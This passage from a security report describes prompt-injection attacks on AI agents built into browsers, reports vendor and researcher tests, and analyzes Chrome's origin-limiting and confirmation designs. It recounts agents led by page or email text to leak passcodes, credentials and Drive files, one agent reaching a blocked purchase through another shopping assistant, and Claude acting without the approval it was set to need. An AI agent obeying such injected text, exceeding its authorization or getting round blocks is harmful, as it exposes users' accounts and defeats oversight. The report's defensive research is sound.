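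Injected text can also reach further than an injected script. A script injected into shop.example runs with that site's origin, so the same-origin policy still prevents it from reading the customer's email on another site. Wang and colleagues point out that injected text works through an agent that remembers what it read elsewhere, rather than running under the page's origin. If the agent has handled payment details on one site, text on the next site can lead it to type them into a form there. A hostile review could therefore affect any account the agent can use, including accounts on sites where the reviewer cannot post.

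## What tests of agentic browsers found

Security researchers have tried such attacks on agentic browsers, which have a browsing agent built in or added as an extension. The most systematic study, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, University of Washington, 2026), assumes that some prompt injections will succeed and examines how much of the browser's usual protection would remain.

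### Which agents read across origins

In late January and early February 2026, researchers tested seven agentic browsers by hand, using web pages they had written about a person called Alice. One page stated that Alice liked cats, and a frame within it from another origin stated that she liked horses. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. Similar pages tested whether the agents could read other tabs, hidden text and password fields.

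An agent may behave differently between attempts, so the researchers recorded a "yes" if it did something even once. After a failure, they repeated the test at least three times in new chats. A "no" is therefore weaker evidence than a "yes", and may only mean that the model declined to do something its software allows.

| Agent | Read a frame from another origin | Read a password shown as dots | Typed text at the user's request |
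|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, when using the user's logins | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, with auto browse |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | No | No | With permission |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows could both read another site's content and type into a page. Stealing data this way requires both abilities, because the agent has to read the data in one place and enter it in another.

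Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that an attacker's page could steal content from another origin through Atlas in Agent Mode. In their test, a user opened the attacker's page, which contained a frame from another origin, and asked for a summary. The agent read the frame, and instructions on the page led it to type its summary, including the frame's content, into a form that automatically submitted it to the attacker.

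The attack also worked in the other direction, with a frame taking content from the page around it. On the checkout page, the advertisement from ads.example could collect the customer's address, which the same-origin policy normally prevents. This version seems more serious because advertisements are part of ordinary pages, while many sensitive sites refuse to appear in another site's frame or appear there without the user's login.

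For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the study showed only that the same access was available. The researchers gave the agents a page with instructions to fill in two fields and asked them to follow those instructions. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, but the other three refused. Their refusals are some evidence of careful training, but the instructions were crude, and the researchers did not try to write better ones.

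Claude for Chrome differed from the other agents tested because Anthropic built it as an extension with access to all sites. It was the only one that could run its own JavaScript in a page, including inside frames from other origins. It could also read a password field that a screenshot would have shown as dots, probably through the DOM. The comparison between extensions and agents applies literally to this product, since it has an extension's access to the page and a stranger's text can influence how it uses that access.

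### What separated the safer designs

The safer browsers gave their agents less information and fewer possible actions. In Firefox AI Mode, the user clicks a button to summarize the page, and the browser sends the model the text of the outer page without any mention of its frames. The model therefore never receives the text of an advertisement in a frame. It also cannot click or type anything.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish between what an agent cannot do because of its software and what it will not do because of its model's training. Firefox's limit is clearly in the software, but for several other products the researchers could not tell which kind of limit applied. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included a frame's content in its summaries, but it never did in the official tests. The researchers suspect that this limit depended on the model.

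A browser that restricted its agent in one way did not necessarily restrict it in others. Edge's agent did not seem to detect frames, yet it was the only one that read several tabs from different origins without asking the user. All seven browsers gave their agents the page as the signed-in user saw it, so even an agent that could only summarize might receive a bank balance.

Information also crossed between sites through stored conversations. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven that it had gathered from different pages and past chats. A phishing site could use this memory to plant a false telephone number for the user's bank, without giving the model any instruction that it could resist. The agent might recognize the site as fraudulent during the visit but repeat the number weeks later, when it no longer connects the number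 with the site.

The restrictive designs were safer largely because they did less. The University of Washington notes that Firefox, the least risky browser tested, was also the most limited. The study shows that an agent that only summarizes pages doesn't need the broader access, but it doesn't show that a browser can order an item while keeping an advertisement's text away from the model.

### How the vendors responded

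Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, and Perplexity also declined it. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

OpenAI's reason is partly fair, since the researchers used a simplified injection on Atlas. But their report was about what an injection could reach once it succeeded, and a vendor can reduce that without seeing a new injection. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, the only product on which the researchers completed the attack. The other results describe software from early 2026.

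In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft and confusion between login sessions in several agentic browsers. The firm did not name the products because the affected vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

### Attacks through signed-in accounts

The Washington researchers used invented pages. Others have shown what an agent can reach in accounts like those a real user has.

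In August 2025, Brave reported an early example of a flaw in Comet, a competing browser from Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, said the flaw affected users who asked Comet to summarize a page. Comet gave part of the page to its model without distinguishing the user's instructions from the page's content, according to their explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Agentic Browser Security*. In the demonstration, a comment on Reddit led the agent to open the user's Gmail, find a one-time passcode and post it in a reply where the attacker could read it, according to Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*.

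The summary required only permission to read one Reddit page. The agent also used permissions to read email and to post as the user, which it had because the user was signed in to both sites. Beebom reported at the time that Perplexity had only partly fixed the flaw.

Perplexity had already hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before launching it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the firm extracted private information from Gmail with four prompt injection techniques. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, which recounts the work from Brave's side.

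The browser security company LayerX tested six tools: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. One step sent the agent to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. All six agents copied login credentials from a file there and gave them to an attacker. Again, the task needed only one website, but the agents used the user's session on another.

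Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported the test on 24 June 2026, but LayerX had sent most of its reports to the vendors in October 2025. Its list of outcomes therefore covers about eight months:

| Tool | Reported to the vendor | Outcome listed by LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | October 2025 | Report closed or ignored |
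| Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser | October 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

LayerX sells protection against such attacks. It does not report how many attempts failed, so the test shows that the attack was possible on each tool but not how often it would work. LayerX had placed the credentials in a plain text file for the test.

In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge's Copilot. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that when a user asked Claude to summarize the inbox, a single email prepared by the attacker led Claude to send out the contents of the user's Gmail and share the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

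Two of the demonstrations exposed gaps in vendors' existing protections. In one, Comet used the user's unlocked 1Password extension to take every stored password. Keeping passwords from the model therefore gives limited protection if the agent can operate the password manager. In the other, Atlas put items in the user's Amazon basket with the attacker's address, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked the checkout. Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. Complete mediation would have required a check on every route to a purchase, including requests to that assistant.

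According to Notebookcheck, some vendors issued patches, while others said their agents were working as intended. Zenity twice got around Perplexity's attempt to block access to local files. The published account gives no success rates, so these demonstrations are best taken as evidence of how much damage one successful attack can do.

### An extension that takes over the agent

A malicious extension can gain an agent's authority without manipulating the model. Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed this in September 2026 with a method he called BragJack. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), it worked on the AI features of five products.

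In each product, software in the browser can see the screen and take actions, while a model on the company's servers sends it commands. The browser software accepts commands from only one trusted website, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. An extension can't give it commands directly, but it can change web pages, including those on the trusted site.

Weizman's extension needed two common permissions. One let it change web pages, as ad blockers do, and the other, declarativeNetRequest, let it alter the browser's network traffic. The extension used these to insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands from there as though it were the vendor.

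| Product | What the extension gained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots and browser profile | Fixed in January 2026 |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile and browsing history | Paid a $7,000 bounty |
| Edge | Control of the agent | Fixed in July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | Paid a $900 bounty |
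| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | Paid a $600 bounty |

Palo Alto Networks reported the Chrome flaw to Google before the fix. The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. Trent (2026) adds in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that a hijacked agent could summarize the user's email and send the summary out.

Let E be the set of accesses that the user granted to the extension and A the set that the agent has. An extension that can command the agent can use

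E ∪ A

even though the user approved only E for it. Suppose a user installs an extension that may work only on perplexity.ai and alter traffic there. Chrome's site warning would mention that one site. If the extension took over Comet's agent, however, it could act on every site where the user was signed in and read files on the computer.

An extension with access to all sites would gain less from the user's accounts, because its host permission already lets it act in the user's logged-in sessions. It would still gain access to local files and, in Chrome, the camera and microphone, which no host permission covers.

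Each check in this chain works correctly. The browser confirms that the extension may change the trusted page, and the agent's software confirms that the command came from that page. But neither check detects that an extension wrote the command, so the agent becomes a confused deputy, using the user's authority to carry out the extension's command. This is possible because the extension has access to the whole page, which includes the means of controlling the agent as well as the displayed content.

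LayerX found a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension. According to CyberScoop, the extension accepted messages from any script running in a trusted origin without verifying what was running the script. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore send Claude hidden instructions.

These attacks require the user to have already installed the malicious extension, which offers only modest protection because harmful extensions do get through store review. The Hacker News describes BragJack as a demonstration, with no known attacks of this kind. A browser could close this route by blocking extensions on the few pages that control its agent. Ad blockers and password managers would still work on every other page.

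### More robust models

AI companies also train their models to ignore instructions in page text. Some argue that if a model did this well enough, its unneeded access would rarely cause harm, and the main effect of narrow permissions would be to prevent agents from doing useful work. The three refusals in the Washington study and OpenAI's fix for the LayerX attack give this argument some support.

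How safe a model is in practice depends on how often attackers can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but a thousand attempts bring it back to 63%. Each time an agent reads a review containing malicious instructions on a busy shopping site, the attacker gets another attempt without doing any more work.

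Real attempts are not independent. The same text may fail against the same model every time, in which case the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure may do better than the formula predicts. A success rate measured by trying fixed text once is therefore weak evidence of how often a persistent attacker would succeed. A developer's attack success rate is hard to interpret without the type of attack, the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

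Roesner and Kohlbrenner call the contest between injections and model defences an arms race, and cite OpenAI's acknowledgement in December 2025 that models cannot be perfectly protected. Models have improved much since then, but Zenity's demonstrations in August 2026 still succeeded against products from five companies. Parker calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to agentic browsers, and Google's Chrome restricts the sites an agent can use rather than relying on the model alone.

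Some leaks happen without injected text or any other attack on the agent, so resistance to injection cannot prevent them. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize a page and write the summary into a text box on it. If the page contains a frame from another site, the agent may do roughly what the user asked and copy the frame's content into the box, where the outer page can read it.

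An agent can reveal private information through its choices. *AgentTell* (2026) tested six models over 9,760 sessions to measure whether a website could infer a user's data on another site from how the agent carried out its task. The pages contained no hostile text or requests for the private data. For example, an agent that had read about a user's diabetes in an email might choose sugar-free products at a shop, and the shop could infer that the user has diabetes. This would not violate the same-origin policy, because the agent never copies the email.

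BragJack also bypasses the model's resistance to instructions in web pages. Trent calls the method "Prompt Forcing" because the extension supplies the agent's complete instructions. Training a model to follow its user's commands and not those in web pages would give it no basis for refusing commands that appear to come from the user.

Better models reduce how often an agent misuses its access, while narrower permissions limit what it can do when that happens, whether an attacker manipulated the model or it misread a request on its own. Improvement in models is a reasonable argument for allowing more access where a mistake would do little harm, such as reading public product pages. There is still little reason to leave the order button available to an agent that is summarizing reviews, because the user loses nothing if the browser blocks it.

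## Limiting an agent to the websites a task needs

Something has to work out what a task needs before a browser can block everything else. In December 2025, shortly before it launched auto browse, Google published a design that makes part of this decision website by website. An agent that turns a recipe into a grocery order could use the recipe site and the grocer's site, but not the user's email or bank, even if the user is signed in to both.

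### Two sets of origins

Parker calls the main mechanism Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome would keep one set of origins whose content the model may read and another where the agent may also click and type. If R is everything the agent may read and W the part of R where it may also act, the grant for a task is

G = {(agent, read, any content from R)} ∪ {(agent, click or type, any element on W)}

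The planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and picks the next action, proposes origins as it works. A gating function then decides which are relevant to the task. The gating function receives no page content, so text in a hostile review cannot reach it directly. The review may still lead the planner to propose a new origin, but the planner cannot add it without the gating function's approval.

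The browser withholds from the model any frame whose origin is outside R. On the checkout page, the model would not receive the advertisement from ads.example. Firefox AI Mode gets the same protection by leaving out every frame, whereas Chrome's design includes relevant ones. If the shop keeps its card field in a frame from pay.example, the gating function has to allow pay.example before the agent can fill in the field.

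The sets can grow during a task. When the planner tries to open an origin outside R, a variant of the action-checking model described below judges whether the site is relevant before Chrome adds the origin and loads the page. The same check applies when a page sends the tab to a new origin on its own. The planner can also use pages that the user has explicitly shared in the session.

### The action-checking model

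Origin sets do not distinguish one button from another on a permitted site, so the design also relies on a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic. After the planner picks an action, the critic compares it with the user's stated goal and approves or rejects it. If the critic rejects the action, it gives feedback so the planner can revise its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

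The critic is meant to supply the missing fifth item in an access check, namely whose instruction the agent is following. It does this indirectly, by checking whether the action serves the user's goal. If the user asked the agent to place an order, a click on the order button should pass, even if a stranger's text prompted it.

The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, to keep page text from misleading it. Parker does not list the metadata, and choosing it is difficult. The command `click [15]` means little without the button's label, which the website writes. If the critic receives the label or the text the agent is about to type, either may carry words from a hostile page. If it receives neither, it cannot distinguish typing "red lentils" into a search box from typing the user's home address there. Parker claims only that the critic receives no "unfiltered" web content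 and that a page cannot poison it "directly", which is less than complete isolation.

The dual-LLM pattern, which separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act, partly inspired Chrome's critic. Chrome's planner both reads untrusted text and acts, so the critic can block a bad action but cannot prevent the text from misleading the planner into proposing another.

### Addresses the model writes

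Opening a page also sends information, because the website's server receives the address that the browser requests. A misled agent could leak a passcode by opening an address such as https://recipes.example/?note=482913. Making the recipe site read-only would not prevent this, because the agent doesn't have to click or type anything on the page. Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which would exclude an address made up to carry a passcode.

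An agent limited to the websites a task needs could still, in principle, leak a small amount of information through its choice of pages. Picking one of *n* known pages reveals up to log₂ *n* bits. With 1,024 recipe pages, each visit could reveal 10 bits, so two visits could encode a six-digit passcode, which has just under 20 bits. The attacker would have to get the agent to follow the encoding scheme and would need access to the site's visitor logs, so this is much harder than having the agent fill in a form.

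### Fixed rules and model judgments

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which origins are relevant to the task | A model, at least for new origins during the task |
| Whether the planner receives a frame's content | A fixed rule that consults the readable set |
| Whether the agent may click or type on an origin | A fixed rule that consults the writable set |
| Whether the agent may open an address the model wrote | A fixed rule |
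| Whether an action serves the user's goal | A model |
| Whether a page contains a prompt injection | A classifier that scans each page the agent sees |

A fixed rule produces the same result however persuasive a page is. But the rules about frames and clicks depend on the two sets, which depend on a judgment of relevance. That judgment can be wrong even if it isn't based on page text, because an attacker can also choose a website's name. For example, if a comment under the recipe recommends https://grocer-vouchers.example, the name alone makes the site look relevant to a grocery order.

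Chrome has some fixed checks on where an agent can act. In the source code of Chromium (2025), the reasons for refusing to act on an address include that it is a bare numeric IP address or that its domain imitates a known one. A newly registered domain that resembles no existing site would pass both checks.

No public figures show how often the two models make mistakes. Parker says Google runs automated attacks against the agent and uses the success rate to judge each change, but he does not give the rates. Google also offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries, which should encourage people to look for failures but does not show how common they are.

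### From a recipe to a basket

Suppose a user is signed in to a recipe site and a grocer, and asks, "Put the ingredients for the lentil soup on recipes.example in my basket at grocer.example." Under the full design, the task would run roughly as follows:

1. The gating function makes the recipe site readable and the grocer's site writable.
2. Chrome opens the recipe. The planner receives the recipe and the readers' comments, which carry the site's own origin, but not the advertisement in a frame.
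3. The planner moves to the grocer's site with the ingredients in its history.
4. It searches for each ingredient and clicks "Add to basket". Before each action, the browser checks that the grocer's origin is writable and the critic checks that the action fits the request.
5. The agent stops when the basket is full. If the planner went on to place the order, the critic should reject the action, and Chrome would try to get the user's confirmation before a purchase anyway.

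Suppose a reader's comment misleads the planner. The table compares the full design with a simpler version that has only the read-and-write set, which must therefore include the recipe site too.

| What the misled agent tries | Full design | Read-and-write set only |
|---|---|---|
| Open the user's webmail | The gating function should refuse | The gating function should refuse |
| Post the user's home address under the recipe | The browser blocks it | The origin limit allows it |
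| Post the home address in a product review at the grocer | The origin limit allows it | The origin limit allows it |
| Change the email address on the grocery account | The origin limit allows it | The origin limit allows it |

The critic may still reject an action that the origin limit allows. The fixed rules give no protection within a writable site, because they let the agent use every control on it.

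They also permit data to move from any readable site to any writable one through the agent's history. The number of routes from one origin to a different one is

|W| × (|R| − 1)

The recipe task has one such route, or two if both sites are writable. An agent that compares ten shops and can click in all of them has 90 routes, while an unrestricted agent on 50 signed-in sites has 2,450. Limiting the sites removes most of the routes, but a single route can still leak data if the source is private. If the ingredients came from a friend's email instead of a public recipe, the agent could read the user's mail site and post a passcode from the inbox in a product review.

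A stricter browser that asked the user whenever data crossed from one origin to another would interrupt harmless transfers and miss some harmful ones, as Zverev and colleagues show. In one of their tasks, an agent checks a discount on a deal site against the regular price on a shopping search engine, so it has to carry the product's name across. The transfer is harmless, but the browser would still ask for approval. In another case, an injected instruction tells the agent to copy a private recovery email address into a public profile on the same website. This does harm without crossing origins, so the browser would not ask. Chrome's sets would let the product name through without a prompt, but they would not stop the recovery address either.

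Google also sells businesses controls that inspect the data itself. In an August post, *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote that Chrome Enterprise Premium inspects the data that agents move and can block transfers of personal or financial information to public AI models. The post gives the example of an agent that reads profiles on a networking site and creates candidate files in a recruiter's system. That task requires moving personal data between two sites, so a general ban on such transfers would break it.

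The site limit would probably help more against Hossen's approval-screen attack than against the webhook attack. The user had asked only for a summary of a page on another origin, which would have been good reason for a gating function to block the approval screen, although the screen belonged to a related service and might have seemed relevant. In the webhook attack, the agent would probably have been allowed to write to the settings site, and nothing in the user's request would have shown the critic that the address was wrong.

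### What Chrome had shipped by late 2026

Parker wrote that the version Google had built when it published the design tracked only the read-writable set, and that Google would tune the system to cause less friction. Keeping two sets may be awkward in practice, because an agent often has to click to read. It may need to close a cookie notice, use a search box or open the next page of results. Each of these would require write access, even if the user only wanted information.

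According to a Chromium file dated 15 January, evidently from 2026, the browser allowed navigation within the same origin, checked other navigation against fixed lists of allowed and blocked sites, and sent anything on neither list to a further check. The file has one set of origins that the agent may open without further confirmation and another of sensitive origins that the user has approved, but no separate set of read-only origins.

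A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent could read a frame from another origin, so Chrome also did not seem to withhold frames consistently. This would be expected if Chrome had no separate readable set, but a gating function might also have classified the frame as relevant to a question about Alice's animals.

By 17 April, auto browse had launched and Google was adjusting its protections based on real use, according to Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*. The default settings in Chromium's code, in a copy from June 2026, show which checks the browser would make if nobody changed them:

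| Setting | Default in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control moves to other origins | On |
| Ask the user before opening a sensitive site | On |
| Confirm moves to new origins | Off |
| Let the agent's tool requests add new origins implicitly | On |
| Hide frames in screenshots | Part of a screenshot feature that was off |

With these defaults, the browser would stop the agent at blocked or sensitive sites but would not request a relevance check for each new origin. Users may have had different settings, because Google can change them remotely. Comments in Chromium's code describe a check in which the browser asks a server to approve the new origin, and Google's servers may also have checked relevance before sending the browser an action. The frame setting was also narrower than the published design. Even with the screenshot feature on, the browser would by default hide only frames from a different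 site, and a site includes all the origins under one registered domain. For example, a frame from help.shop.example would stay visible on a page from www.shop.example.

Google has since confirmed the general approach but not the details. Berschadski described both the critic and a limit to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not distinguish reading from writing. A listing of Chromium's code from the same month still included tests for origin gating. Google does not appear to have announced that the separate read-only set has shipped. The safest interpretation is that Chrome limits which sites an agent may use, while the split between reading and acting remains part of the design.

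In July, Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome, because giving your accounts to AI* that Google's always-on agent could use a person's signed-in accounts and saved credentials through Chrome, with permission. According to Kanchwala in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, auto browse reached paying subscribers in India in October on desktop and Android, where it can build grocery orders.

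### Narrower across sites, unchanged within them

An agent limited in this way is much closer to least privilege than an extension with access to all sites. Its grant covers a few relevant origins instead of every site the user visits, and it lasts for one task, whereas an extension's host permission lasts until the user removes it. The improvement is greatest when the task is clear and needs few sites. For an open-ended flight search, the gating function may have to allow a dozen airlines and travel agents.

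Within a site, the agent's access is still as broad as an extension's. A read-only set of sites would help considerably with tasks that need no clicks, such as summarizing the reviews, though the agent could still read the saved addresses on the checkout page. Chrome's first version lacked this set, and therefore lacked the design's strongest protection for tasks that only read.

The design also meets complete mediation at the level of origins, at least for actions. Chromium's January code runs safety checks before each action, not only when the page loads. The August listing includes a test with "toctou" in its file name, short for time of check to time of use. In bugs of this kind, something changes between the check and the action, such as a pop-up appearing where the agent is about to click. The browser remembers which sensitive origins the user has approved, but it keeps a separate record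 for each task, so an approval should not carry over to the next one.

Reading is harder to mediate, because removing the mail site from R (the sites the agent may read) halfway through a task would stop the agent from reading more emails but leave those it had already read in its history.

All of this depends on the browser tracking where each piece of content came from, and agents that work outside the browser may not have that information. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) examined the data Android passes to agents that read the screen through its accessibility features. It found that the fields it inspected did not give the origin of each element of a web page shown inside an app. Such an agent could not apply Chrome's rule by itself, because it could not determine which site each piece of text came from.

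Google engineers have also proposed that browsers enforce limits on agents that control them through WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that lets outside programs operate a browser. IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026) reported on 24 November that the proposal would restrict which sites an agent may visit and whether it may click or type there. A user could let an agent look for products in a shop but keep it off an external payment site, and could withdraw permission during the task. Google hopes other browsers will adopt the mechanism, but it is still a prototype and Google has not decided whether to put it in Chrome. The mechanism also treats all the buttons on a site alike, so an agent with permission to click could still press "delete".

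## Asking the user before an action

Chrome's limit on websites treats the order button like any other control on a shop's page, so agents often rely on the user to approve a purchase. Requiring a second party to agree before the action completes applies separation of privilege, another of the eight principles of 1975. Under this principle, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because no single accident or deception can open it.

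Asking the user before an action works only if the user judges the action independently of the agent. If a hostile review misleads the agent into making a purchase, and the agent describes the purchase to the user as a normal step in the task, the user may be deceived too and approve it. Confirmation also adds no protection if the agent can press the consent button itself, as in Hossen's tests.

### When agents ask

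Chrome's agent asks the user before taking some actions and hands others to the user to complete. The table combines Parker's description of the design with Google's April 2026 help page.

| Action | What Chrome does | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a banking or medical site | Asks the user | A fixed list of sites |
| Signing in with a saved password | Asks, unless the user has already allowed it for that site | A fixed rule |
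| Sending a message, changing the user's data, submitting a form or scheduling an event | Aims to ask | Apparently a model's judgment |
| Completing a purchase, accepting terms of service or creating an account | Tries to get permission or asks the user to take over | Apparently a model's judgment |

Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before making purchases or sending messages. He compares this check to Google's other safety classifiers, which suggests that a model decides when to ask the user.

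A fixed list of sites fails when a site is missing from it. Anthropic, whose Claude in Chrome asks before opening financial sites, admits that it has probably missed some sites in its categories. A model can fail on any site by misjudging what a button does. The shop in the checkout example is neither a bank nor a clinic, so the agent asks before ordering only if a model recognizes that the click will spend money. Google warns on its help page that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible if it does.

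Other products may ask less often than their settings suggest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. But when Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's agent mode in May and June 2026, they found no way to approve or deny what it did in its remote browser, and it opened Gmail there without asking. They also set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for an email tool, but Claude created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their request.

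### Standing approvals

Claude in Chrome's option "Always allow actions on this site" is a standing approval, and so another remembered authority check.

Suppose that on Monday a customer asks Claude to summarize the reviews on the checkout page. Claude asks for permission to click "Show more reviews", and the customer chooses the standing approval. The customer has considered one access, but the browser stores a much larger set:

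Considered: (Claude, click, "Show more reviews", Monday)

Stored: {(Claude, any action, any element of shop.example, until revoked)}

Suppose that on Monday a customer gives Claude standing approval to act on a shop's website. On Thursday the customer asks whether a kettle is still in stock. Claude reads a review containing hostile instructions and follows them, opening the account settings and making an old address the default for deliveries. Claude does not have to ask first, because Monday's approval covers the whole site. According to Anthropic, Claude still asks under a standing approval before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, but clicking on a saved address seems to be none of these.

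The customer's decision is the same on both days, but the task has changed, so the agent needs different access. The stored approval does not record the task it was given for, so the browser cannot detect that the approval is out of date.

These approvals also accumulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found that remembering approvals was the most common way to reduce prompts. Each "always allow" expands what the agent may do, and few products show the user the total of what they have allowed. Claude in Chrome is better than most because its settings list the approved sites and let the user revoke their access, but the user still has to think to look there.

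### Whether people read the prompts

Early research on phones suggested that many users overlook permissions. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before the user installed it. Slides by Egelman (2012), a member of the team, report that 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and that 42% did not know the permissions existed.

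Recent figures for AI agents come mostly from programming tools, which ask before running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its programming agent. In March, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people fail to read the prompts, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if repeated prompts wear down attention.

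Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with the automated check. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. And blocking an obviously dangerous command is easier than deciding whether a customer wanted a particular order.

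Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied tasks closer to a browsing agent's. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. Approval varied by action, with 30 of 34 participants allowing an unrequested call to the airport but only 7 of 34 letting the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling.

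Another group in the study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, yet they approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action individually. Fewer prompts therefore do not always lead to more careful answers. However, no real money or data was at stake, and some participants may have liked the extra help.

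Prompts also fail in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users did not review the agent's actions individually, sometimes because they had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

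These results show how prompts can violate the 1975 principle of psychological acceptability, which requires controls that people can routinely use correctly. Users get too many prompts, and the prompts are often about commands or sites, while users think about goals, such as buying a kettle. This mismatch may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of its proposed plans but only 3% of its permission requests, since a plan describes the work in terms closer to the user's own. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach.

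### Predicting the user's answer

A system could ask the user less often by predicting their answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a permission assistant that predicts how a user would answer requests to share personal data. About 200 people read scenarios in which an agent wanted data for a task, and chose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it.

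The assistant first uses collaborative filtering, which predicts the user's choices from those of people who have made similar choices. A language model then receives these predictions, along with the user's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy, and predicts whether the user would allow the request.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all requests | 85.1% |
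| Correct predictions, high-confidence requests only | 94.4% |
| Share of requests predicted with high confidence | 25.9% |
| Refusals that the assistant predicted as grants | 15.2% |
| Grants that the assistant predicted as refusals | 14.8% |
| Correct predictions with no record of the user's decisions | 66.9% |

The 94.4% figure requires sending about three-quarters of requests back to the user. The 85.1% figure is less impressive because 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions were grants. A program that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the assistant was without any record of the user, but it would have overridden every refusal. With the full record, the assistant still overrode about 350 of the 2,319 refusals.

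The assistant was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused requests that people would have allowed. Wrongly refusing a request is safer than wrongly allowing one, but a shopping agent using the assistant would often get stuck at the checkout. The test also left out every answer in which people wanted to decide again next time. Those answers may be the hardest to predict, since the person expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

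Even perfect predictions of what the user would approve would not give least privilege, because the user may approve much more than the task requires. When participants mistakenly thought that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it in about 78% of cases. An assistant that learned from those answers would reproduce the mistake.

Another objection to predicting consent is that the user has not given it. A customer who would probably have agreed to order a kettle may have a reason to refuse that is not in the record, such as having bought one elsewhere that morning. Wang, Li and Tian argue that intent can come only from the human, and that no model can supply information the user never gave. Prediction also removes the user's approval as a second check on the agent's actions.

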